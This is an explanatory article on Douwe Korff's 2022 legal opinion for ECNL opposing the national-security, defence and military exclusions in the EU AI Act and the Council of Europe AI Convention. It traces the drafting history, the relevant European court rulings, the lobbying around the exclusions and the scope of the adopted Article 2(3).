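# Douwe Korff on the EU AI Act's National-Security Exemption and Human-Rights Gaps

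## The draft AI Act, the campaign and the court rulings before October 2022

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates others closely and leaves most alone. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. In October 2022, while the text was still being negotiated, the Dutch lawyer Douwe Korff wrote a legal opinion against excluding those fields. He wrote it for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on the law affecting civil society.

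Korff was by then emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University and an associate of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford. He had once been head of Europe research at Amnesty International, and he began working on data protection in the 1980s, when he advised Amnesty on it. *State and corporate power, human rights and privacy*, a case study that London Metropolitan University submitted to a national research assessment, describes his later career. In 2008 he wrote a paper on privacy and counter-terrorism that the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights issued as his own official position. With Ian Brown of the Oxford Internet Institute, he wrote an opinion against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which campaigners circulated widely before the agreement failed. The university was making a case for his influence,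 so it may overstate his part in that defeat. He sat on the advisory council of the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think-tank, and worked closely with Privacy International and with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. According to Biometric Update's *Articles By Douwe Korff*, he became data protection officer of ValidSoft, a voice-biometrics company, in 2018.

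### What the Commission proposed

The Commission's draft sorted AI by risk. It banned a few practices, such as "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities. It classed systems in fields like policing, border control and hiring as "high-risk". Their makers would have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The draft required disclosure for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes. All other AI was subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

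The draft AI Act banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except where "strictly necessary" to find victims such as missing children, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to trace suspects in serious crimes. Each use needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which had to be satisfied on the evidence that the use was necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police could begin using it and seek authorisation afterwards. Uses allowed under these exceptions therefore remained subject to the draft Act, and a body outside the police could refuse them.

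An exclusion, which Korff calls an "exemption", removes a whole field from the Act's scope. An intelligence agency that runs the same cameras under a national-security exclusion doesn't need authorisation under the Act, keep to its list of permitted aims or provide the documentation it requires. Other law may still restrain the agency, and much of the dispute is about whether that is enough.

The Commission's draft excluded military AI but had no exclusion for national security. Article 2(3) excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) linked this to the EU's common foreign and security policy. Article 2(4) excluded foreign authorities and international organisations when they use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state.

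### How national security came into the text

The draft gained a national-security exemption within about seven months. The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months, and the country that holds it redrafts pending laws. Slovenia held it in late 2021. After 18 governments had sent written comments, the Slovenians extended the exemption in Article 2(3) to AI "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) of 22 November, they called this the main change to the Act's scope and justified it in one sentence, saying that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. They cited the wrong treaty for this, an error they corrected a week later in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021).

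The Slovenians argued at more length about military AI. In a new version of the recital, they wrote that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. They added that a system developed exclusively for military purposes falls under the Act once somebody uses it for anything else, but that sentence covered only military systems.

By the following summer, debate in the Council was mainly about how to word the exclusion. The Czech government, preparing to take over the presidency, reported in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that "a vast majority in the Council" strongly supported the exclusion. The Czechs offered four wordings, based on two choices. The clause could cover either AI "developed or used" for security purposes or AI "placed on the market or put into service" for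 them, and it could keep or drop the word "exclusively". The paper included an option to return to the Commission's text on the definition of AI, another disputed point, but no such option on national security.

The word "exclusively" matters because security agencies and police forces buy much the same software. A company might sell a face-matching program to both. If the exclusion covers only products marketed exclusively for national security, the company can hardly claim it for that program. Without the word, a single intelligence customer might be enough to qualify. The Czechs themselves warned that deleting it "could create some ambiguity" about which systems were excluded.

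The Czechs' next draft, in July 2022, excluded military, defence and national-security activities "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", according to Biometric Update, a trade news site relaying a report by Euractiv. On its face, that wording takes in private contractors. Thomas Mangin, reporting for Agence Europe, wrote that most governments welcomed the exclusion, while several wanted it made clearer what it covered. A fourth draft followed on 19 October. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* presented it as a wider exemption that would let security staff use any AI at all. In the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), the Czechs explained that they had moved the exclusion of use from a separate paragraph, 2(3a), into Article 2(3) and deleted the old paragraph. At least some of the exemption's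 breadth therefore predated the October draft. The phrase about the type of entity remains in the adopted Act, according to a post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law.

### Article 4(2) and the two catalogues of rights

The governments based their legal case for the national-security exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges the EU to respect the essential functions of the state and ends by declaring that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". This declaration matters because the EU has only the powers that the treaties confer on it. On a broad reading, the EU has no authority over anything done in the name of national security. A narrower reading lets each state set its own security policy but requires it to follow EU law whenever its measures affect something EU law governs, such as the sale of software or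 telephone companies' handling of customer data.

The choice between these readings also determines which rights a person can invoke. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and agencies in everything they do, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. If an activity falls outside EU law, the Charter therefore does not apply to a national agency that carries it out.

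The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states. Each state that has joined the Convention must secure its rights, including respect for private life, to everyone within the state's jurisdiction, whichever arm of the state is acting. The Convention therefore always covers national intelligence services, and people who have exhausted their remedies at home can take the state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU itself had not joined the Convention by 2022, so nobody could sue its police agency, Europol, or its border agency, Frontex, in Strasbourg. Complainants against those agencies had to rely on the Charter.

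The two also differ in legal force. Where EU law applies, a national court must set aside a statute that conflicts with the Charter. A Strasbourg judgment obliges the state to remedy the violation, but it does not itself set aside the statute, and it usually comes years after the event.

### La Quadrature du Net: what "national security" covers

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on how far Article 4(2) goes. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and other associations had challenged French rules that made telecoms and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for all their customers. The rules also let the authorities order automated analysis of such data for terrorist threats. Belgian lawyers and rights groups had challenged a similar data-storage law in Belgium. Several governments argued that these measures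 served national security and so fell outside EU law.

The Court disagreed. It held in paragraph 99 that states define their own essential security interests, but that the mere fact that a measure protects national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". An EU directive on privacy in electronic communications governs what telecoms companies do with data, and the contested laws imposed duties on those companies. The Court read the directive's own security exclusion as covering only the activities of state authorities, so the directive still applied to the companies' processing. The Court added that the directive does not apply where a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on providers. In that case, the people affected must look mainly to national law and the Human Rights Convention.

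In paragraph 135 the Court defined national security for the first time. It means preventing and punishing acts that could "seriously destabilise" a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The Court was concerned above all with direct threats to the population, society or the state itself, such as terrorism. Most crime, including most serious crime, is far from grave enough to meet this definition.

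The definition helps governments as well as their critics. The Court considered national security important enough to justify deeper intrusions than fighting crime can. A state that faces a serious threat to national security, genuine and either present or foreseeable, may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, provided a court or an independent body can review the order. It may not order such blanket retention to fight crime, even serious crime.

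### The passenger-data judgment: criteria that rewrite themselves

The ruling of 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19, four days after the date on the Czech options paper, was about software that picks people out, whereas La Quadrature du Net was mostly about storing data. Airlines hold a passenger name record for each booking, with details such as the itinerary, contact address and means of payment. A 2016 directive requires them to send these records to a special unit in each member state. The unit checks the records against police databases and "pre-determined criteria", patterns meant to flag travellers whom nobody yet suspects. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, challenged Belgium's implementing law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

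The Court of Justice upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly. States may use the system against terrorism and against serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They may not apply it to all flights within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat, and they may not open the data to their intelligence services for purposes the directive does not list, as Belgium had done. The judges also had figures showing that, when officers checked the automated matches by hand in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six people had been flagged wrongly.

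In paragraphs 193 to 195, which deal with artificial intelligence, the Court reasoned that criteria must be "pre-determined", so a program cannot revise them as it runs. It therefore ruled out machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court also noted that under the directive an officer must review every match individually, and the flagged traveller must be able to contest the result. With an opaque system, it might be impossible to understand why the program had flagged someone. Using such a system might then deprive people of the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees, in particular when they want to show that the result was discriminatory.

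The prohibition rests on the Court's interpretation of one word in one directive, and it may not cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze. The warning about opacity would apply equally to a frozen model, but the Court worded it conditionally and did not announce a general ban on systems that nobody can explain.

### ECNL's campaign and the decision to seek an opinion

On 30 November 2021, the day the Council's working party was due to discuss Slovenia's text, EDRi and more than a hundred other organisations published a joint statement on the AI Act. They asked for more bans, duties for the bodies that use high-risk systems as well as those that make them, and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. Complaints about national security soon followed. EDRi's review of the negotiations, *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, called the growing national-security loopholes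 in the Council's drafts a "concerning trend".

ECNL challenged the exclusions in March 2022, with proposals endorsed by seven groups, including EDRi, Access Now and the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* first examines the word "military". It points out that the EU treaties refer to military "assets", "means", "tasks" and "capabilities" but never define military "purposes". This leaves unclear whether soldiers on a peacekeeping mission who scan faces in a crowd are doing so for a military purpose, and whether the answer changes if a civilian unit on the same mission does it.

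On national security, ECNL cited paragraphs 99 and 135 of La Quadrature du Net. It also argued that the AI Act sets basic requirements for products, mostly that they be accurate, robust and secure, and does not tell states how to run their security policy. These requirements, it reasoned, matter most where mistakes do the most harm. ECNL also doubted that anyone could sort products by purpose in advance. Its example was Pegasus, the phone spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally a national-security tool but which clients had allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. A developer, it wrote, will not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat. A blanket exclusion could let a practice that the Act bans come back under a national-security label.

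The product argument is the stronger of the two when applied to selling AI, but it is weaker when applied to using it, since a rule on when an agency may scan a crowd does affect how the agency works. ECNL's proposed amendment also had a weakness, in its treatment of national security. It would have limited the military exclusion to defence operations under the common foreign and security policy. For national security, it provided that any exemption would be "without prejudice" to EU law in activities that are subject to EU law, but the dispute was about which activities those were.

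ECNL had already relied on Korff for its reading of La Quadrature du Net, citing a study of data transfers to the United States that he and Brown wrote for the European Parliament in July 2021. ECNL's amendments had no visible effect in the Council, where the governments based their position on a claim about the limits of EU power, which called for a legal answer. Meanwhile, the same issue had arisen at the Council of Europe, which was circulating a "zero draft" of a convention on AI and human rights. ECNL believed that legislators there also wanted to exclude national security and defence. It commissioned one opinion on both texts and hoped it would inform the people drafting them. Time was short because the Czech presidency wanted the governments to settle their common position on the AI Act in December 2022.

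## Korff's October 2022 opinion: the legal case against the exclusions

Korff's opinion for ECNL starts from the right to an effective remedy before a court under Article 47 of the Charter. Korff argued that this remedy is worthless if an opaque program flags somebody as a risk, because neither the person nor the judge can find out why. He considered this a breach of the "essence" of the right. He concluded that the EU must ban opaque AI wherever EU law applies, and that other AI must meet strict conditions.

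Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit most rights if the limit is proportionate, but the law must leave the essence of the right intact. A government can't justify destroying that essence by pointing to the number of terrorists it expects to catch. The Court of Justice applied this reasoning in 2015, in the first case that the Austrian activist Max Schrems brought over Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. It held that legislation fails to respect the essence of Article 47 if it gives people no legal means to see their data or to get it corrected or erased. If opaque AI also destroys the essence of a right, no safeguards can make it lawful, which is why Korff concluded that it should be banned.

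The 2022 passenger-data judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Ligue des droits humains*, gives some idea of how strict the conditions for explainable AI might be. The court required screening criteria that count circumstances in a traveller's favour as well as those against. The criteria must not put people of a particular religion or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, even if they are worded neutrally. Officers who review a match must apply clear, objective criteria and drop the match if they find nothing to support a reasonable suspicion. They must also document the whole process so that others can check whether it was lawful.

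### How far the passenger-data judgment supports a ban

The judgment Korff mainly relied on is narrower than the ban he drew from it. The Court based its exclusion of self-learning systems on the word "pre-determined", which there is no reason to expect in most other EU laws on policing. It warned that opacity might deprive people of a remedy, but did not find that opaque AI breaches the essence of Article 47.

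Korff conceded much of this by quoting Christian Thönnes, a lawyer who had worked on a parallel German challenge to the directive. Others had praised the judgment for prohibiting self-learning algorithms in surveillance. In Verfassungsblog's *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022), published two days after the ruling, Thönnes replied that "strictly speaking, this is not true". He read the Court as objecting to systems that rewrite their own criteria without human involvement "and/or" to systems too opaque for a court to review. Korff's argument depends on the "or", because if the prohibition covered only systems with both faults, an agency could use an opaque model as long as the model stayed fixed. Thönnes added that future software might produce satisfactory explanations of its results, and that some training methods already combine machine learning with human intervention. Security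 agencies could therefore avoid the prohibition by choosing products with these features.

Later commentators disagreed about how much the Court had prohibited. In *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (2023), Kuşkonmaz read the judgment as a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms, which is close to Korff's view. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), found the key passage "rather ambiguous" and thought it allowed machine learning under very strict conditions. Thönnes, writing with Niovi Vavoula in Verfassungsblog (2023), still considered the exact scope of the prohibition debatable, but both had no doubt that the Court insisted on meaningful human intervention.

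Gerards also explained why agencies might not want a fixed model. A model is trained on a snapshot of the data, so it soon loses its value if it cannot adapt as new information about suspects and their habits comes in. An agency can retrain the model, but it must then show that a human really reviewed the changes. She was also sceptical about relying on people, because officers who draw up risk profiles from experience bring their own stereotypes, and their profiles may be no easier to understand than a program's. This weakens Korff's contrast between opaque machines and accountable humans, although a judge can at least question an officer.

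The Court also accepted some secrecy, which is a further difficulty for Korff. During the administrative procedure, police need not show a traveller the criteria or the program, provided the traveller can understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the program, and so must the traveller, "except in the case of threats to State security". The traveller can therefore still have a remedy when the state knows its reasons and shows them only to the judge. That remedy fails if the police don't know the reasons themselves, because they have nothing to show the judge. Korff's argument is strongest against systems whose reasons the police don't know, and it needs a definition of "opaque" that separates these from systems that are merely secret.

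The Court of Justice ruled again on explanations in February 2025, after an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, the Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that giving her the algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

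This ruling supports Korff's premise that people must understand a decision before they can challenge it, but it gives less support to a ban. A company can often work out how different data would change a result by rerunning the program with altered inputs, even if nobody understands how the program works internally. The customer may learn from such a test that a higher income would have got her the contract, but she may not learn whether the weight given to income was justified. A person whom police suspect of terrorism needs to know more than a phone customer does. The case also arose under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which does not govern police work against crime or national-security activities outside EU law.

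Korff wanted the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, to declare a general ban. In March 2025 the Board addressed the judgment's passages on automated processing in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It recommended clear rules on what authorities must tell travellers and courts, and accepted that some exceptions may apply, but this recommendation does not prohibit a class of software. The academic lawyers Galetta and Hofmann (2023) had also favoured fixing such systems, arguing in *Evolving AI-based automation* that public authorities can make AI decision systems fit for the rule of law and the general principles of EU public law.

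### An intelligence agency flags a traveller

Korff applied his argument to national security agencies, police and border bodies, the military, and foreign authorities that cooperate with European police. National security agencies are the hardest case for his argument, because the La Quadrature du Net judgment allowed what Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* calls "purely governmental action" to fall outside EU law. An agency that collects data with its own equipment and analyses them with its own program may therefore fall outside the Charter. Korff's fifth and sixth conclusions concern these agencies' contacts with bodies bound by EU law.

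Suppose an agency intercepts messages and runs them through a neural network, which flags a woman who is about to fly from Lisbon to Warsaw. The agency sends the airport police her name and a risk score. The police stop her, question her until she misses her flight and put her on a watch list.

The score alone is poor evidence. Suppose the network screens ten million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If it catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, it will still produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will be planning an attack. For this reason, Thönnes called a high rate of false alarms in passenger screening "a mathematical near-certainty".

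The woman can't use the Charter against the agency, but she can use it against the police, because an EU directive governs how police forces handle personal data. If she asks why they stopped her, they can only say that the agency gave her a high score. On Korff's reasoning, the police may not act on that score, even though someone else ran the program, because they can't give a court the reasons behind it.

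The passenger-data judgment supports him if the police unit that screens airline records is involved. That unit may compare passenger records only with databases of wanted or suspect people and objects. The CJEU rejected a reading that would have let the unit search databases that intelligence services run for other purposes. It reasoned that such searches could build detailed profiles of people merely because they intended to fly. The authorities that fight terrorism and serious crime must themselves manage the national databases the unit uses. A score in an intelligence file therefore cannot serve as a match. The judgment does not settle what happens if the agency telephones the airport police directly.

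A closer parallel to that situation is a visa case from November 2020, *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, which the Court cited in the passenger-data judgment. The Netherlands had refused visas because other EU states objected to the applicants. The Court of Justice required the Dutch authorities to name the objecting state and the specific ground for refusal. It also held that Dutch courts could not review whether the objection was justified, and that applicants had to contest it in the state that made it. If judges treated the woman's case the same way, the police would have to disclose that an agency had flagged her. She would still have to sue the agency under national law, where she could not rely on the Charter.

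Police will object that they have always acted on tips they can't fully explain. An officer who receives an anonymous call may watch the person, look for other evidence and act on that, and it is hard to see why a computer's tip should be worse. Much therefore depends on what the police do after receiving the tip. In December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case on German credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. *SCHUFA*, too, was a case under the General Data Protection Regulation, but the same reasoning would help the woman if officers routinely stopped whomever the agency flagged, and much less if they had investigated first.

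### Police bodies and foreign partners

The position of Europol, Frontex and national forces applying EU law is simpler, because the Charter binds them all. The Commission's draft AI Act covered most of their AI. The main gap was a clause that exempted AI in the EU's large border and police databases if it was in service before a cut-off date, unless legislators later changed those systems significantly.

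If opaque AI already breaches the Charter, as Korff argues, it is unlawful whether or not the AI Act covers it. Excluding it from the Act does remove duties that apply before anyone is harmed, such as documentation, testing and human oversight. Without these, enforcement depends on individuals discovering that a program has flagged them and having the means to sue, which few people on a secret list will manage. This is a good practical reason to oppose the exclusions, but it does not show that the Charter forbids them.

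Foreign authorities are outside the EU's direct control, so his argument has to rely on the agreements the EU signs with them. The Court of Justice set a strong precedent in 2017, when it stopped a planned agreement on sending passenger records to Canada because several of its terms were incompatible with the Charter. By the same logic, the EU could not agree to send data to a partner that would screen it in a way the Charter prohibits, whatever the AI Act provided about the partner's software. It would be hard to find out whether a partner does this, because a foreign police force has little reason to tell Europol how its programs work.

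### Military AI as a product

The Commission had justified the exclusion of military AI by citing the EU's common foreign and security policy, where governments mostly decide by unanimity and the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction. Korff replied that AI for "exclusively military" use covers much more than that policy. An army also guards its barracks, defends its airspace and helps after floods, usually without any EU mission. In his eighth and ninth conclusions, he also argued that a company that places a product on the market is engaging in an economic activity, even if the customer is an army, and that EU directives already govern the defence trade. One directive from 2009 sets tendering rules for defence contracts, and another from the same year simplifies licences for moving defence products between member states.

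These arguments refute the claim that the EU has no power over military software, but they do not show that it must use that power. The EU can choose when to legislate for the single market, and the treaties do not oblige it to cover every product. The market argument also does not apply to software that an army writes for itself, because nobody sells it.

Governments can also rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It allows a member state to take the measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with producing or trading arms, munitions and war material. A state may also withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. So even if the AI Act had covered targeting software, a government might have refused to show an EU regulator the technical file.

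Article 346, however, is an exception that a state must invoke for particular measures. Under the Court's case law, the state must also show that it needs them. The measures may not distort competition in products that are not intended for specifically military purposes. In 2012 the Court considered the Finnish army's purchase, without an open tender, of a turntable for electromagnetic measurements. It held that the equipment itself had to be specially designed, developed or modified for military purposes, and that the army's intended use was not enough. A face-matching program that a company sells to both soldiers and police would probably fail that test. Legislators could have copied this approach by keeping military AI inside the AI Act and allowing states to withdraw specific systems.

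The Court also ruled in line with Korff's general argument in 2021, when a former Slovenian soldier claimed overtime pay for guard duty. It refused to exempt everything soldiers do from EU working-time law. It exempted actual operations, operational training and some other activities for which the rules would not work, but not ordinary service. However, the directive it was interpreting did not expressly exclude the armed forces as a whole, whereas the governments negotiating the AI Act wanted to write an exclusion into the Act.

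The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think-tank, agreed with the governments that states' sovereign right to ensure their national security and protect their advanced defence capabilities justified the military exclusion. But it found the case for leaving military AI to national governments alone "increasingly feeble", partly because the technology's effects cross borders, and called for strict EU and international norms. This policy argument does not depend on Korff's view of the law.

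### What the Human Rights Convention adds

Where the Charter does not apply, Korff turned to the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the woman at the airport could eventually bring a case against the agency's state in the European Court of Human Rights. He considered this only a partial substitute because he found that court less strict on surveillance than the EU Court of Justice.

*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, from May 2021, supports his argument. Campaigners had challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications, which Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed. The Strasbourg Court accepted that a state may run such a programme, but found a violation because of three faults, all of which a government can fix while continuing to intercept. A minister rather than an independent body authorised the warrants, applications did not describe the kinds of search terms that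 analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person.

The judges also accepted that a remedy can be effective even if the agency never notifies the people it has watched, so long as they can complain to an independent body that sees the secret material. In the woman's case, such a body could examine the agency's files and question its staff, but it would learn little if the staff did not know why the network had flagged her. *Big Brother Watch* leaves open whether that alone would violate the Human Rights Convention, and it does not support the near-automatic ban that Korff drew from the Charter.

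### The defence exclusion in the AI Convention

Korff's criticism of the planned AI Convention relied on how the Human Rights Convention treats war. Article 15 allows a state to derogate from (suspend) some of its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must notify the Council of Europe, and its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the ban on torture, and it may depart from the right to life only for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. The Strasbourg Court enforces these conditions. Excluding defence from the AI Convention would mean giving up a model that the Council of Europe had used since 1950.

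He cited European Court of Human Rights cases from Northern Ireland, Chechnya and Turkey to show that the model works in armed conflict. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), the Court accepted Britain's derogation and its internment of suspects without trial, but condemned the army's and police's interrogation methods as inhuman and degrading. In *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996), it agreed that Kurdish separatist violence had created an emergency but held that this did not justify detaining a man for fourteen days without bringing him before a judge. Russia never declared a derogation for Chechnya, so in *Isayeva v Russia* (2005) the Court judged the bombing of a crowded village by the ordinary rules on the right to life and found that Russia had violated them.

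All of these conflicts took place on the state's own territory, where the Human Rights Convention clearly applied. It is harder to apply the Convention to wars abroad. In January 2021 the Strasbourg Court held that Russia did not have jurisdiction, in the Convention's sense, over the people caught in the five days of active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia. Korff's argument was therefore weakest on the battlefield, where armies most want to use AI. It became stronger in July 2025, when the Court distinguished the Georgian case and held Russia responsible for its military attacks in Ukraine before Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022.

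Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute excludes "matters relating to National Defence" from the organisation's scope. As the cases show, the Strasbourg Court has still ruled on soldiers' conduct, so the exclusion cannot mean that Council of Europe treaties never apply to armies. But it does give governments a respectable reason to keep a new treaty away from defence.

Korff also checked 25 treaties for similar clauses and found a military exclusion in only one. This is useful evidence against the claim that such treaties must exclude defence. Its weight depends on how many of the other 24 deal with things armies do, since drafters have no reason to exclude defence from a treaty that hardly touches it. The survey also cannot show that an exclusion is unlawful. States may decide what a new treaty covers, and the one exclusion Korff found suggests they have done so before. Leaving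 defence out of the AI Convention would not release armies from the Human Rights Convention, but they would have no new duties specific to AI.

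## The exclusions as adopted and the replies to Korff's argument, 2022 to 2026

On 6 December 2022, within two months of Korff's opinion, the Council adopted its common position on the AI Act and kept the exclusion he had opposed. Under the Council's text, the Act would not apply to any AI sold or used for "activities concerning military, defence or national security", whoever carried them out. The text no longer contained the word "exclusively".

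The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, kept the Commission's original clause, which excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents. The final text kept the governments' exclusion for national security but restored the word "exclusively".

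### The campaign and the lobbying

ECNL continued to campaign against the exclusions during these negotiations. In September 2023 its Francesca Fanucci and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, called on the EU and the Council of Europe to drop blanket exemptions for military, defence and national-security AI. They also wanted agencies to assess the risks of such systems before deploying them and throughout their use. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) summarised their argument that a system the Act banned as an unacceptable risk could be "resuscitated" for national security. Their demand for risk assessments was milder than Korff's call for a ban on opaque AI, and governments could have met their demand without giving up any particular tool.

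Governments and police forces were lobbying in the other direction, mostly out of public view. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, and the EU Observer later examined more than 100 documents, including some from meetings where governments' representatives prepare the Council's decisions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* reported in January 2025 their finding that France had led a campaign to let police and border agencies bypass the ban on remote biometric identification in public places. Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Hungary, had expressed support. Germany also called for looser requirements in policing, migration and border control in autumn 2022, which critics quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said went against its own coalition agreement.

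The police also lobbied, through the European Clearing Board, an informal body set up by senior officers. *Automating Authority*, a report by the London civil-liberties group Statewatch, quotes a document about the board that credits its lobbying with "important changes in the Council position", including changes to the definition of AI and the rules on remote biometrics. Officers had an interest in overstating their success, and their list does not include national security.

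Biometric Update also blamed the French-led campaign for the national-security exclusion. The campaign can explain only part of it, because Slovenia had put the exclusion into the text in November 2021 and most governments supported it by the following summer. The records are better evidence of how police won exceptions inside the Act.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Under the adopted Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. The article also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU are also excluded if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those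 purposes.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the purpose of the work. It covers a private contractor who analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service as fully as it covers the service itself. It also covers a police force while it is protecting national security. It does not cover an intelligence service's work on an ordinary fraud investigation.

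"Exclusively" is harder to apply, because the article attaches it to both selling and using a system. Suppose a company writes a program that matches faces in street footage against a database. If the company sells it only to an intelligence service, and only for national-security work, neither of them has any duties under the Act. If the company also sells it to the police, the Act covers the product, and the company must make it comply with the requirements for high-risk systems once these take effect. The police must follow the Act's rules on use, but the intelligence service may run the same program in ways that the Act forbids to the police.

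Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, also covers programs that change hands. An intelligence service that takes over a program made for the police remains outside the Act when it uses the program for national security, whether or not it modifies it. If the service lends its own program to detectives investigating burglaries, even for a week, the program comes within the Act and the detectives' force must make sure it complies. The lawyers Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, doubted that this would work in practice. A military system that police borrowed for a riot would probably count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules, but they saw no guarantee that anyone would obtain one.

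A police force might also run the program at a climate protest and call the protest a threat to national security. If that description is correct, the Act does not apply. A climate protest would rarely meet the definition in La Quadrature du Net, which requires a danger capable of seriously destabilising the country. But the Act does not include that definition or require the police to get approval before invoking the exclusion, so somebody would have to find out what they had done and then challenge it.

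The word "exclusively" therefore limits what companies can sell without complying with the Act much more than it limits what agencies can do with the products they buy. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an online guide to the Act, obscures this difference by describing exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. A program designed for the police does not fit that description, yet an intelligence service may use it without complying with the Act.

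A government that wanted a broader reading of the exclusion could also cite Recital 24, whose opening sentence describes it without the word "exclusively", much as the Council's 2022 text did. The article's use of the word should prevail, because the article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it.

### Korff's demands and the adopted text

The legislators did not adopt Korff's main demand, a ban on AI whose results nobody can explain or challenge. They gave people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. As Statewatch points out, this right does not extend to people outside the EU, such as visa applicants, who must rely on data-protection law or the Charter. It also does not apply to systems excluded by Article 2(3).

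The legislators partly followed Korff's argument that a company selling software takes part in the EU market whoever the customer is. They applied it to companies that sell to both police and security agencies, but not to those that sell only for excluded purposes. ECNL, summarising the opinion, had asked that any national-security exemption be proportionate and leave the EU's internal market and data-protection laws intact, but Article 2(3) has no proportionality test.

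ECNL's summary also opposed any exemption for military and dual-use systems. The Act as adopted covers dual-use products if their makers also market them for civilian or police work, but excludes purely military ones. The seller's or user's purpose is enough to exclude a product, a looser test than the one the Court of Justice applied to the Finnish army's turntable.

The legislators added a condition for foreign authorities that the Commission's draft had lacked. Under Article 2(4), police and judicial bodies of non-EU countries, and international organisations, are exempt from the Act when they use AI in cooperation with the EU or its members, provided that they offer "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. Statewatch gives the example of INSIGHT, a platform that Interpol, the international police organisation, is developing partly with money from European states. Interpol intends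 it to match faces and other biometric data and to make predictions. A European police force could send data to Interpol, which could process it in ways the Act would not allow, and the force could then use the results at home. Statewatch calls this "data-laundering".

Constantino and van der Linden objected that the agency seeking the cooperation would also decide whether its partner's safeguards were adequate. They suggested requiring a court's permission before authorities use such information against people in the EU. Recital 22 partly answers the objection by assigning the assessment to the authorities that supervise police and courts under the Act. It also makes European bodies responsible for using the results lawfully. But a recital cannot create a binding duty, and national supervisors in the EU have no power to inspect Interpol's software.

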